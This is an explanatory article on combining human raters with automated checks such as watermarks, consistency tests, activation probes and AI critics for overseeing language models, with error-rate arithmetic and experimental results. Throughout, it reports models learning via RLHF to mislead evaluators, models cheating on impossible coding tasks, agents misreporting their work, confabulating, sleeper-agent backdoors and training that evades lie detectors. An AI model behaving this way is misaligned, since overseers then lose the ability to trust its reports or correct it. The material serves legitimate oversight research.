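# Pairing human raters with automated checks that read signals people cannot perceive

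## What human raters do and what automated checks can read

Companies that build large language models, which power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people called raters to judge what the models write. Developers use these judgments to train a model, evaluate it before release and monitor it afterwards. Raters miss some errors because they are too subtle or too technical, or because the model's output includes persuasive arguments for them. Automated checks can catch some of these errors using signals that a person looking at the output would never notice. The checks also make mistakes, and researchers have begun to study how to pair them with raters.

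### How developers use ratings

The best-known training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many of these picks to score outputs the way a person would, and the developer then adjusts the language model so its outputs score higher. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the method to the observation that nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a complex request, but people can often recognize one. Safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, also depend on human judgments, as do benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weak points.

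In the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as tasks for crowd workers. Roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges on the company's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human ratings as noisy, subjective and different from one rater to the next. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* points out that most of the major RLHF papers do not report how often their raters agreed. Having several people rate the same output reduces random noise but not mistakes they all make, and these shared mistakes become more likely as outputs get harder to judge.

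### When outputs outgrow the rater

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably judge unaided. The term's meaning has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) credits an early definition to Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 were concerned with making good use of limited human oversight. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. Cost and difficulty are both still part of the problem. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) names the expense of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of tasks such as summarizing a book or writing intricate code. Some authors prefer the term "amplified oversight". Jain, Bridgers and colleagues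 (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, explain that "scalable" can also suggest merely covering a large number of inputs.

In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described the worry as two crossing lines, with models' ability rising past people's ability to supervise them. Beyond that point, RLHF can go wrong because the reward model learns what raters approve of. It does not penalize errors that raters cannot see, and it may even reward persuasive ones. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training on such an imperfect reward taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong.

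*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers ways to improve human raters, including careful selection and training, better review interfaces and structured deliberation, but predicts that all of these will fall short on hard tasks because human judgment has limits. Other proposals split a task into pieces that a person can check, or have AI systems debate each other in front of a judge. Some results are encouraging. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than they did alone, and better than the assistant did alone. Yet *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

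### Three families of non-perceptual checks

A non-perceptual check is an automated test that relies on something a person would not notice by examining the output. These checks fall into three families, according to what they read.

A statistical signature is a measurable regularity that reveals how someone or something produced a text, an image or a set of numbers. The watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed is a deliberate one. Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the software marks a random part of the vocabulary as "green" and makes green tokens slightly more likely. The text reads normally. A program that can reconstruct the green lists counts the green tokens and asks whether chance could explain the total. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green at each step and a text of *T* tokens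 contains *g* green ones, the test statistic is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With half the vocabulary green, an unwatermarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. A count of 140 gives a z-score of about 5.7, which almost never happens by chance. Researchers have since applied the method to language models that do not write strictly from left to right. In *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands*, Kim, An and Han (2026) detected at least 96% of watermarked responses while wrongly flagging 1% of other text. A watermark is evidence only of where a text came from, not of whether it is true.

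A consistency constraint is a rule that correct answers must jointly satisfy. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested a chess engine that plays better than any human grader. They could not judge the value of a given position, but they knew that two equivalent boards must have the same value, and they found pairs to which the engine gave opposing values. They also found that the language model GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get worse over time, and that an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record. Each answer looks unremarkable by itself, so a rater who sees one at a time has no reason to object. A violation proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which, and a model that is consistently wrong passes the check.

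The remaining family of checks uses a model's activations, the long lists of numbers a neural network computes while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognize some property, such as deception, from those numbers. The simplest design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages them over all the tokens and compares the score with a threshold. It adds very little computation, since the model has to compute the activations anyway.

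Anthropic's system card gives an idea of what activations can hold. Asked to describe an image that nobody had attached, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a description. Its written reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing, but an internal feature that Anthropic had labeled "missing attachment" was active at the time. (Anthropic found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into separate components, and not with a trained probe. The source of the signal is the same.)

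An AI critic is a language model that explains in ordinary language what is wrong with an output. Like the other automated checks, critics catch errors that raters miss, but raters can more easily verify what they report. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained critics that found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though the critics also invented some bugs. If a critic writes that a particular function fails on an empty list, a rater can look at that function and see whether it does. A probe score of 0.93 gives the rater no such claim to check. Some alarms do lead to a fact that a person can confirm, such as a missing attachment, but when they don't, the only reason to believe the check is its past error rates.

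### What developers do with the verdict

The same probe can be used to raise alarms, to choose what people review, or as part of the training reward, and its mistakes have different consequences in each role.

Google DeepMind uses probes as alarms. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes now used in user-facing versions of Gemini. When a probe's score passes the threshold, the system can intervene without waiting for a person, so false alarms affect legitimate users. False alarms are common in cybersecurity because a request to defend a network can look much like a request to break into one.

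A check can select items for review and leave the final decision to someone else. During the later training of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic sampled transcripts and flagged those on which a worrying feature was more active than on 99% of a reference set. A Claude-based system then grouped and filtered the flagged transcripts, and staff read the most concerning ones. Routing similarly sends each item to whichever judge is expected to do better on it. Kramár and colleagues used their probe's result when its score was very high or very low and passed the uncertain middle, about 8% of prompts, to a more expensive language model. The combination made fewer errors than the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Jain and colleagues ran an AI fact-checker up to 50 times on each sentence, used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence, and sent the 280 of 1,918 sentences with confidence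 of 0.62 or lower to human raters.

A check can also supply part of the reward, for example by penalizing a model whenever a lie detector flags its answer. This is the riskiest of the three uses, because training then pushes the model toward any answer the detector doesn't flag, including lies it misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes both outcomes. Its detector responded to whether answers were true, but also to incidental features of the wording, enough that the researchers could write an answer by hand that fooled it. Anthropic fixed some training problems that its feature monitoring had exposed, but says it never used the feature activations as a direct training signal.

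### Reading an error rate

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 1% are bad (the base rate). A check flags 90% of the bad outputs (its detection rate) and 5% of the good ones (its false-alarm rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good outputs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The check sounds accurate, yet only 90 of its 585 alarms are right. That proportion, about 15%, is its precision. Good outputs outnumber bad ones 99 to 1, so a small percentage of the good ones still swamps a large percentage of the bad ones. For a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false-alarm rate *f*,

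precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

If the false-alarm rate falls to 1%, precision rises to 48%. If bad outputs are ten times rarer, at 0.1%, fewer than 2% of the original check's alarms are correct. Overall accuracy doesn't help either, because a check that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of the outputs in the table, compared with about 95% for the check shown there.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on the use. An alarm that blocks everything it flags would turn away 495 legitimate users to stop 90 bad outputs. The same check works fairly well for choosing what to review, because a person reads 585 items instead of 10,000 and still sees 90 of the 100 bad ones. Used as a training reward, it would penalize more than five good outputs for every bad one.

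*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) treats high detection at a low false-alarm rate as essential for a deployed monitor, because a service that blocks too many conversations becomes unusable. High volume makes this requirement stricter. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests, across tens of millions of runs in five months. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced 500,000 alerts for every ten million runs.

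Researchers often summarize a check with a single number, the AUROC, which is the chance that the check scores a random bad item above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC is convenient because it does not depend on a threshold, but this can also make it misleading. It averages the detection rate over every possible false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, while a deployed monitor has to keep its false-alarm rate below one or two percent. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect when an AI agent had misreported its work to a user. One probe had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. On the 10,000 outputs above, it would find 19 of the 100 bad ones and raise 99 false alarms.

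A false-alarm rate also depends on which good items it was measured on. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, and at that setting their probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defense. The false-alarm rate can be much higher on harder items. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), built to catch harmful requests, flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. Published error rates will also be wrong if the labels for which items are bad are wrong. Jain and colleagues relied on high-quality human raters for these labels. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to tell when an AI agent had misreported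 its work to a user, and took their labels from a language model that compared each agent's report with the record of its actions.

*Safetywashing* (2024) lists two opposing claims among the intuitive arguments it calls dubious: that automated checks such as anomaly detectors and AI lie detectors would handle many of the failures scalable oversight is meant to address, and that nobody could supervise superhuman systems without scalable oversight. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, regard it as an open question whether people and AI together can beat either alone on realistic tasks. The narrower, practical question is which signal to trust, on which items, and for which of the three uses. Error rates are only part of the answer, since a check that catches 90% of bad outputs adds nothing if the raters had already caught the same 90%.

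## When a second check adds information: the mathematical arguments

How much a check adds to a rater depends on how often both miss the same bad output. Calculating this requires the correlation between their mistakes as well as their separate error rates.

### How often two judges miss the same error

Let *p₁* be the share of bad outputs that a rater misses and *p₂* the share that a check misses. Write E₁ = 1 when the rater misses a bad output and E₁ = 0 when the rater catches it, and define E₂ the same way for the check. The covariance of E₁ and E₂ is the rate at which both equal 1, minus the product of their separate rates. It also equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, and a yes-or-no variable with rate *p* has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). Setting the two expressions equal gives

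P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this formula to two language models that both accept a false claim. The derivation doesn't depend on what the judges are, so the formula also holds for a human rater and an automated check.

If the rater misses a fraction p₁ of bad outputs and the check misses a fraction p₂, the fraction that both miss is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₂, and at least p₁ + p₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. For example, if the rater misses 10% of bad outputs and the check misses 5%, both miss between 0% and 5% of them.

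| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Share of the check's misses that the rater catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

The number of errors that both judges miss can therefore vary tenfold while their individual accuracy stays the same. For this rater, an independent check that missed 25% of bad outputs would leave the same 2.5% of joint misses as a check that missed only 5% but whose errors had a correlation of 0.3 with the rater's. However, a check chosen for being different may be less accurate, which can offset the benefit of lower correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families, the correlation fell but the number of shared errors barely did.

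Two judges' mistakes can be correlated even if neither judge influences the other. Suppose a tenth of the bad outputs contain errors that no person could see, and the rater catches everything else. If the check fails on half of that tenth and nowhere else, the rater also misses every bad output that the check misses, which is the worst case in the table. A non-perceptual check's mistakes may have a low correlation with the rater's, because whatever hides an error from a person, such as fluent prose, may not hide it from a program that reads activations. Somebody still has to measure that correlation on bad outputs identified by other means. Unlabelled verdicts are not enough, because they don't show whether two judges who accept the same statement are both right or both wrong.

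### Rules for combining two verdicts

Suppose a rater has a detection rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, and an automated check has rates of 0.8 and 0.05. Assume their errors are independent both among bad outputs and among good ones. If an output is flagged when either one flags it, a bad output is missed only when both miss it, with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the detection rate is 0.94. A good output passes only when both pass it, with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the false-alarm rate is 0.145. If both must flag an output, the detection rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the false-alarm rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

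The table below compares the rules on 10,000 outputs, 100 of them bad. The last column gives the range of costs in which each rule is cheapest, counting only misses and false alarms.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bad outputs missed | Good outputs flagged | Cheapest if one miss costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater alone | 0.70 | 0.10 | 30 | 990 | never cheapest |
| Check alone | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 | 495 | 19 to 67 false alarms |
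| Either objects | 0.94 | 0.145 | 6 | about 1,436 | 67 to 1,411 false alarms |
| Both object | 0.56 | 0.005 | 44 | about 50 | 1 to 19 false alarms |

A screen for rare but very harmful outputs should therefore catch anything that either the rater or the check flags. An alarm that cuts off paying users, where a miss does only moderate harm, should go off only when both flag the output. Requiring both also takes less reading. If the check runs first, a rater reads only the 575 outputs it flagged, whereas accepting either flag means a rater must read the other 9,425.

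Correlated errors reduce detection when either flag is enough and raise false alarms when both are required. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 among both the bad and the good outputs. Flagging an output when either the rater or the check flags it now detects 0.87 of bad outputs instead of 0.94, so the rater adds less than seven percentage points to the check alone, down from 14. Requiring both flags detects slightly more than before, 0.63, but false alarms rise from about 50 to about 308, and the share of alarms that are correct falls from 53% to 17%. Correlated false alarms are plausible because the harmless cybersecurity requests that set off a probe may also alarm a tired rater.

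A weighted average of two yes-or-no votes can never be more accurate than the better judge alone, as Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) point out in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*. When the two judges disagree, the one with the larger weight wins, so the result always matches that judge's verdict.

Averaging becomes useful once one judge reports a degree of confidence. Kerrigan and colleagues combine a person's label *h* with a model's probabilities *m* by Bayes' rule. If the two are independent given the true answer *y*, then

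p(y | h, m) ∝ p(h | y) · p(y | m).

In the example, the rater flags 70% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones. If the check puts the probability that an output is bad at 60%, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A flag from the rater multiplies those odds by seven (0.7/0.1), which raises the probability to 91%. A pass divides them by three (0.9/0.3), which lowers the probability to 33%. The method relies on the check's 60% being calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the outputs with that score are bad.

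Routing sends each output to only one judge, so it saves the most labor. It improves accuracy only if the judges are good at different things and something visible in advance shows which judge is better for each output. Suppose the rater catches 95% of factual errors and 45% of coding errors, while the check catches 60% and 100%. If the two kinds are equally common, the average detection rates are still 70% and 80%. Sending each output to the stronger judge would detect 97.5% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 7.5% if half of the good outputs went to each judge. Flagging an output when either judge objects would detect 99% if the judges' misses are independent within each kind, but would nearly double the false-alarm rate, to 14.5%. If the rater instead caught 70% of each kind and the check 80%, routing could do no better than the check alone.

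### What activations can add

A model computes its activations from its input. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out what follows from this for probes. Let O be everything an observer can see, let A = f(O) be the activations that a fixed model computes from it, and let Y be the property of interest, such as whether the model is about to do something harmful. Once O is known there is only one value A can take, so

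I(Y; A | O) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y. Any rule that uses the activations could be rewritten as a rule that uses the input and runs the model. An observer with the full input, a copy of the model and unlimited computing power therefore learns nothing new from a probe.

No rater is that observer. Someone who sees the product of two large primes has, in the same strict sense, all the information about its factors, but would still benefit from being told them. A probe can help a rater in the same way, by giving the result of billions of multiplications as one number. Raters also tend to see less than the model did. If a model read forty documents and a hidden instruction before answering, and the rater reads only the answer, the activations hold information that the rater doesn't have at all. Gao asks anyone who claims a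 benefit from activations to state which inputs the comparison left out, because otherwise a probe may get credit for information that the rater could have been shown.

The ceiling applies differently to the other non-perceptual checks. A watermark detector uses a secret key that is not in the text, so it can provide information that even a reader with unlimited ability could not get from the text. A consistency check uses the model's answers to other questions, which a rater could read but usually hasn't. A probe has no such outside source. It reads the model's activations, which may hold no sign of a mistake the model has not detected.

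### When people improve on an algorithm

Complementarity means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. Kerrigan and colleagues achieved this in image classification. On one set of photographs, people mislabelled 4.6%, a neural network 6.1%, and the two combined 2.9%. On a harder set of distorted images, people mislabelled 10.0%, the network 11.1%, and the two combined 6.6%. Ten images with known answers were enough to estimate the method's parameters.

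The same work shows that the result depends on calibration as well as accuracy. Kerrigan and colleagues rescaled a network's confidence without changing any of its answers. When the network was overconfident, it overruled people too often, and the combination made almost the same errors as the network. When it was underconfident, the combination followed the person. The best results came from a well-calibrated network. Their theorem expresses this through the confidence ratio, which is the probability a judge gives to the correct answer divided by the probability it gives to all the others. The combination is sure to be right whenever the product of the machine's ratio and the person's is greater than one, so a confident judge who is right can correct a mistaken one only if the mistaken judge is not too confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior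 decision-making* also lists calibration as a condition for teams to outperform their members, including when predicting the results of neuroscience studies, a task on which language models outperform people.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how similar the judges have to be in ability. They used a stricter standard, under which a person paired with a machine must beat both two people and two machines. In their model each judge receives a signal about the right answer, blurred by noise. Let d_H and d_M be the strengths of the person's and the machine's signals relative to that noise, and ρ the correlation between the noise in the two. With equal noise levels, the strength of the best combination is

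d = √((d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²)).

Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlations by asking 145 people to classify distorted photographs and comparing their answers with those of five neural networks. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks. With these correlations, the formula gives mixed pairs a higher combined strength. Two machines of strength 1 with a correlation of 0.7 reach 1.08, whereas a machine and an equally good person with a correlation of 0.4 reach 1.20.

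The advantage disappears quickly as the person becomes weaker than the machine. At a strength of 0.79 the person adds no more than a second machine would, and at 0.4 the person adds nothing. The experiments showed the same pattern across 320 comparisons, with complementarity only in a fairly narrow band where people and machines performed at similar levels. The model predicts that the band would be wider with no correlation, but would still have limits. This is a problem for oversight of outputs that raters can barely judge, because a rater close to guessing contributes very little, however independent the guesses are.

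These numbers may not apply directly to a rater and a probe, because both experiments used photographs with agreed labels and the people had no reason to doubt what they saw. Kerrigan and colleagues also assumed that the two judges' answers were independent given the true label, which was roughly true of their images but may not be true of a long technical report. The condition itself is the useful part for oversight: the rater must be reasonably good on the items in question, the two judges' errors must not overlap too much, and at least one judge's confidence must drop when it is likely to be wrong.

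### Testing whether an expert adds anything

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still use information the algorithm lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for this. Let X be the information available to the algorithm, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the expert's prediction. If the expert adds no information about Y beyond X, then Y and Ŷ are independent once X is known.

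To test this, an analyst pairs cases with identical X and flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. If the expert has no extra information, the shuffled predictions should do about as well as the original ones. The analyst repeats the process many times and counts how often the shuffled predictions have as few errors as the original ones. If this almost never happens, the expert was telling apart cases that looked the same to the algorithm.

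Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, comparing doctors' decisions about whom to admit with a standard risk score based on nine measurements. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors, and would have caught nearly as many of the serious cases (98% against 99%). Yet among 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine measurements, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in two. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The doctors may have been using facts that the score omits, such as whether a patient took blood thinners.

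If X is a check's score, the test can be used to determine whether a rater's verdict adds information among outputs that the check scored alike. Swapping the check's verdicts among outputs that the rater judged alike tests whether the check adds information to the rater's verdict. Both uses require known outcomes and enough closely matched cases. Alur and colleagues warn that their original version does not scale well when X contains many measurements. The test also does not account for decisions that themselves affect the outcome.

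Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, object that passing such a test is not enough to justify consulting a person, because information has value only if it would change a decision. They define boundary regret as the expected loss from sticking with the machine's preferred action after hearing from the person, and prove that its average equals the value of consulting the person.

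In the example of 10,000 outputs, suppose a miss is as bad as 30 false alarms, so that flagging an output is worthwhile whenever the probability that it is bad exceeds 3.2%. An output that the check flags has a 13.9% chance of being bad, which falls to 5.1% if the rater disagrees, still above the threshold. An output that the check passes has a 0.2% chance, which rises to 1.5% if the rater objects, still below it. The rater catches 70% of bad outputs and shifts these probabilities, but never changes a decision. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the threshold drops to 1%, and the rater's objection becomes enough to flag an output that the check passed.

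Shah and colleagues found the same dependence on how bad each kind of error is in real readings of 500 chest X-rays, with 25 combinations of radiologist and diagnosis. When both kinds of error were equally bad, a radiologist's reading tended to help the decision most on the X-rays where it most improved the machine's prediction (an average correlation of 0.48 across the 25 combinations). When false positives were five times as bad, the reading had any value for the decision in only 7 of the 25 combinations. Scarce review time should therefore go to items near the decision threshold, where a rater could change the decision. The estimates depend on accurate probabilities. In simulations, moderate errors in the probabilities made worthless opinions look valuable in up to half of the cases. The calculation also assumes that the automated check's error rates are fixed, but a rater who never changes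 a decision may still notice that those rates have drifted.

### How training undermines independence

All of these calculations assume a fixed set of errors, but training a model on raters' approval changes which errors remain. Suppose a rater misses 100 of 1,000 bad outputs and an automated check misses 50. If training removes every kind of error the rater catches and changes nothing else, the rater misses all 100 of the remaining errors. The check misses only five of those 100 if the rater's and the check's mistakes were independent, about 25 if their correlation was 0.3, and 50 if it was as high as possible. A check that missed 5% of errors before training can therefore miss 25% or 50% of those that remain, even though the check itself has not changed.

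*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this a central objection to having AI agents carry out safety research. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to reviewers, so the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The paper also predicts "alien mistakes" that no human colleague would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Raters are poorly placed to catch such mistakes, but an automated check may do better, since a program can search for revealing file names without relying on a sense of what is normal.

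Correlation matters again when people combine many results into one safety assessment. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that agents with the same weights and training data will make such hidden dependencies more common, and that larger volumes of research will make them harder to find.

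The argument applies only to tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. It doesn't apply to a proof that a computer can verify, and in most sciences later experiments would expose the mistake. The paper singles out alignment because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone found the error. It gives the direction of the effect without estimating its size. Its evidence from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, consists largely of behavior that people did catch, and the paper concedes that many such errors are still relatively easy to spot.

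An earlier argument explains why a model might learn to reproduce its raters' mistakes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show after each plan, and people choose a plan by looking at the predicted footage. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the AI must somehow represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

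People can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for them to know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of those cases correctly. The "direct translator" reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, while the "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If people mislabel some of the data, the human simulator fits it better, because it copies their mistakes. A second human rater would not help catch a human simulator's errors, because by construction they are the errors people make. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues are unwilling to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool every camera at once.

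The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a proposal that uses the difference. The human simulator has to give the same answer when the diamond is safe and when a hacked camera shows identical footage, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening.

The original argument shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They also find it plausible at first sight that training would produce the direct translator, because the AI has already worked out the facts and the reporter only needs to pass them on.

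Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the argument into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a way that a model can learn, every model that performs optimally under all conditions will report what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such a model, and good feedback alone cannot rule it out. The proofs assume that models are optimal in every situation, that developers and models divide the world into the same variables, and that the training method is equally likely to produce any of the models that perform equally well. Real training methods are more likely to produce some solutions than others, such as simpler ones, and nobody knows whether this favors honesty.

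There is some evidence that models contain knowledge they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the gap between what models represent and what they report as empirical, and cites research that recovered truth-related patterns from activations without labels. However, Gorbett and colleagues note that such unsupervised methods can also pick up prominent features unrelated to truth.

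The impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues covers only training that depends on a model's behavior. For future work, they suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. A probe might distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator that gives the same answers. But if developers add the probe's score to the reward, training will favor models that exploit the probe's errors, as it already does with the rater's.

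## Experiments on what raters miss when they judge alone

The calculations above assume a rater's error rate. Researchers have measured this rate in experiments where people decide whether an output is correct, and in others where they decide whether a person or a machine produced it.

### Judging whether an output is correct

The best-known experiment on correctness is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which used models that are now far out of date. In the reading task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

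In one study, RLHF barely changed how often models were right, but it made their mistakes more convincing.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for this task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
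| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They tried as hard as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The trained reading model made up or cherry-picked evidence more convincingly and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Its faulty programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and were harder to read.

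*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* also tested whether a probe could catch what people missed. An existing probe design had reached an AUROC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. The researchers strengthened the design and tried many settings, but the probe's best score on their own RLHF-trained model was little better than guessing. This may be because a planted trigger leaves a distinct trace in the activations, while an ordinary mistake may leave none. A high score on planted deception is therefore weak evidence that a probe will catch errors that arise from ordinary training.

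In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. The code showed that the reading model received only the start of each passage, which in roughly 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model received none of it. A model can hardly learn to answer correctly under those conditions, though it can still learn to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading setups with a newer model, revised prompts and the full passages, and accuracy rose during training from about 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed low but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text cannot fully explain the original result.

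They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. The original researchers replied that many companies also cut long inputs, and that real raters cannot check long sources in the time they have. The dispute is about how often normal training makes a model misleading, and it does not affect the finding that people given three minutes accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers even before RLHF.

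Newer experiments have tested people who oversee agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the tests supplied with the task. Participants knew that those tests covered only basic functions, and they could keep working until they were satisfied. They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

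Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing the results of their first solutions. An obvious failure seems to have made them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though these groups are small.

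In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

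The second study compared ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong results when they saw a flowchart of its steps and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between the designs. In the third study, people found errors faster with a new interface based on the checklist, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

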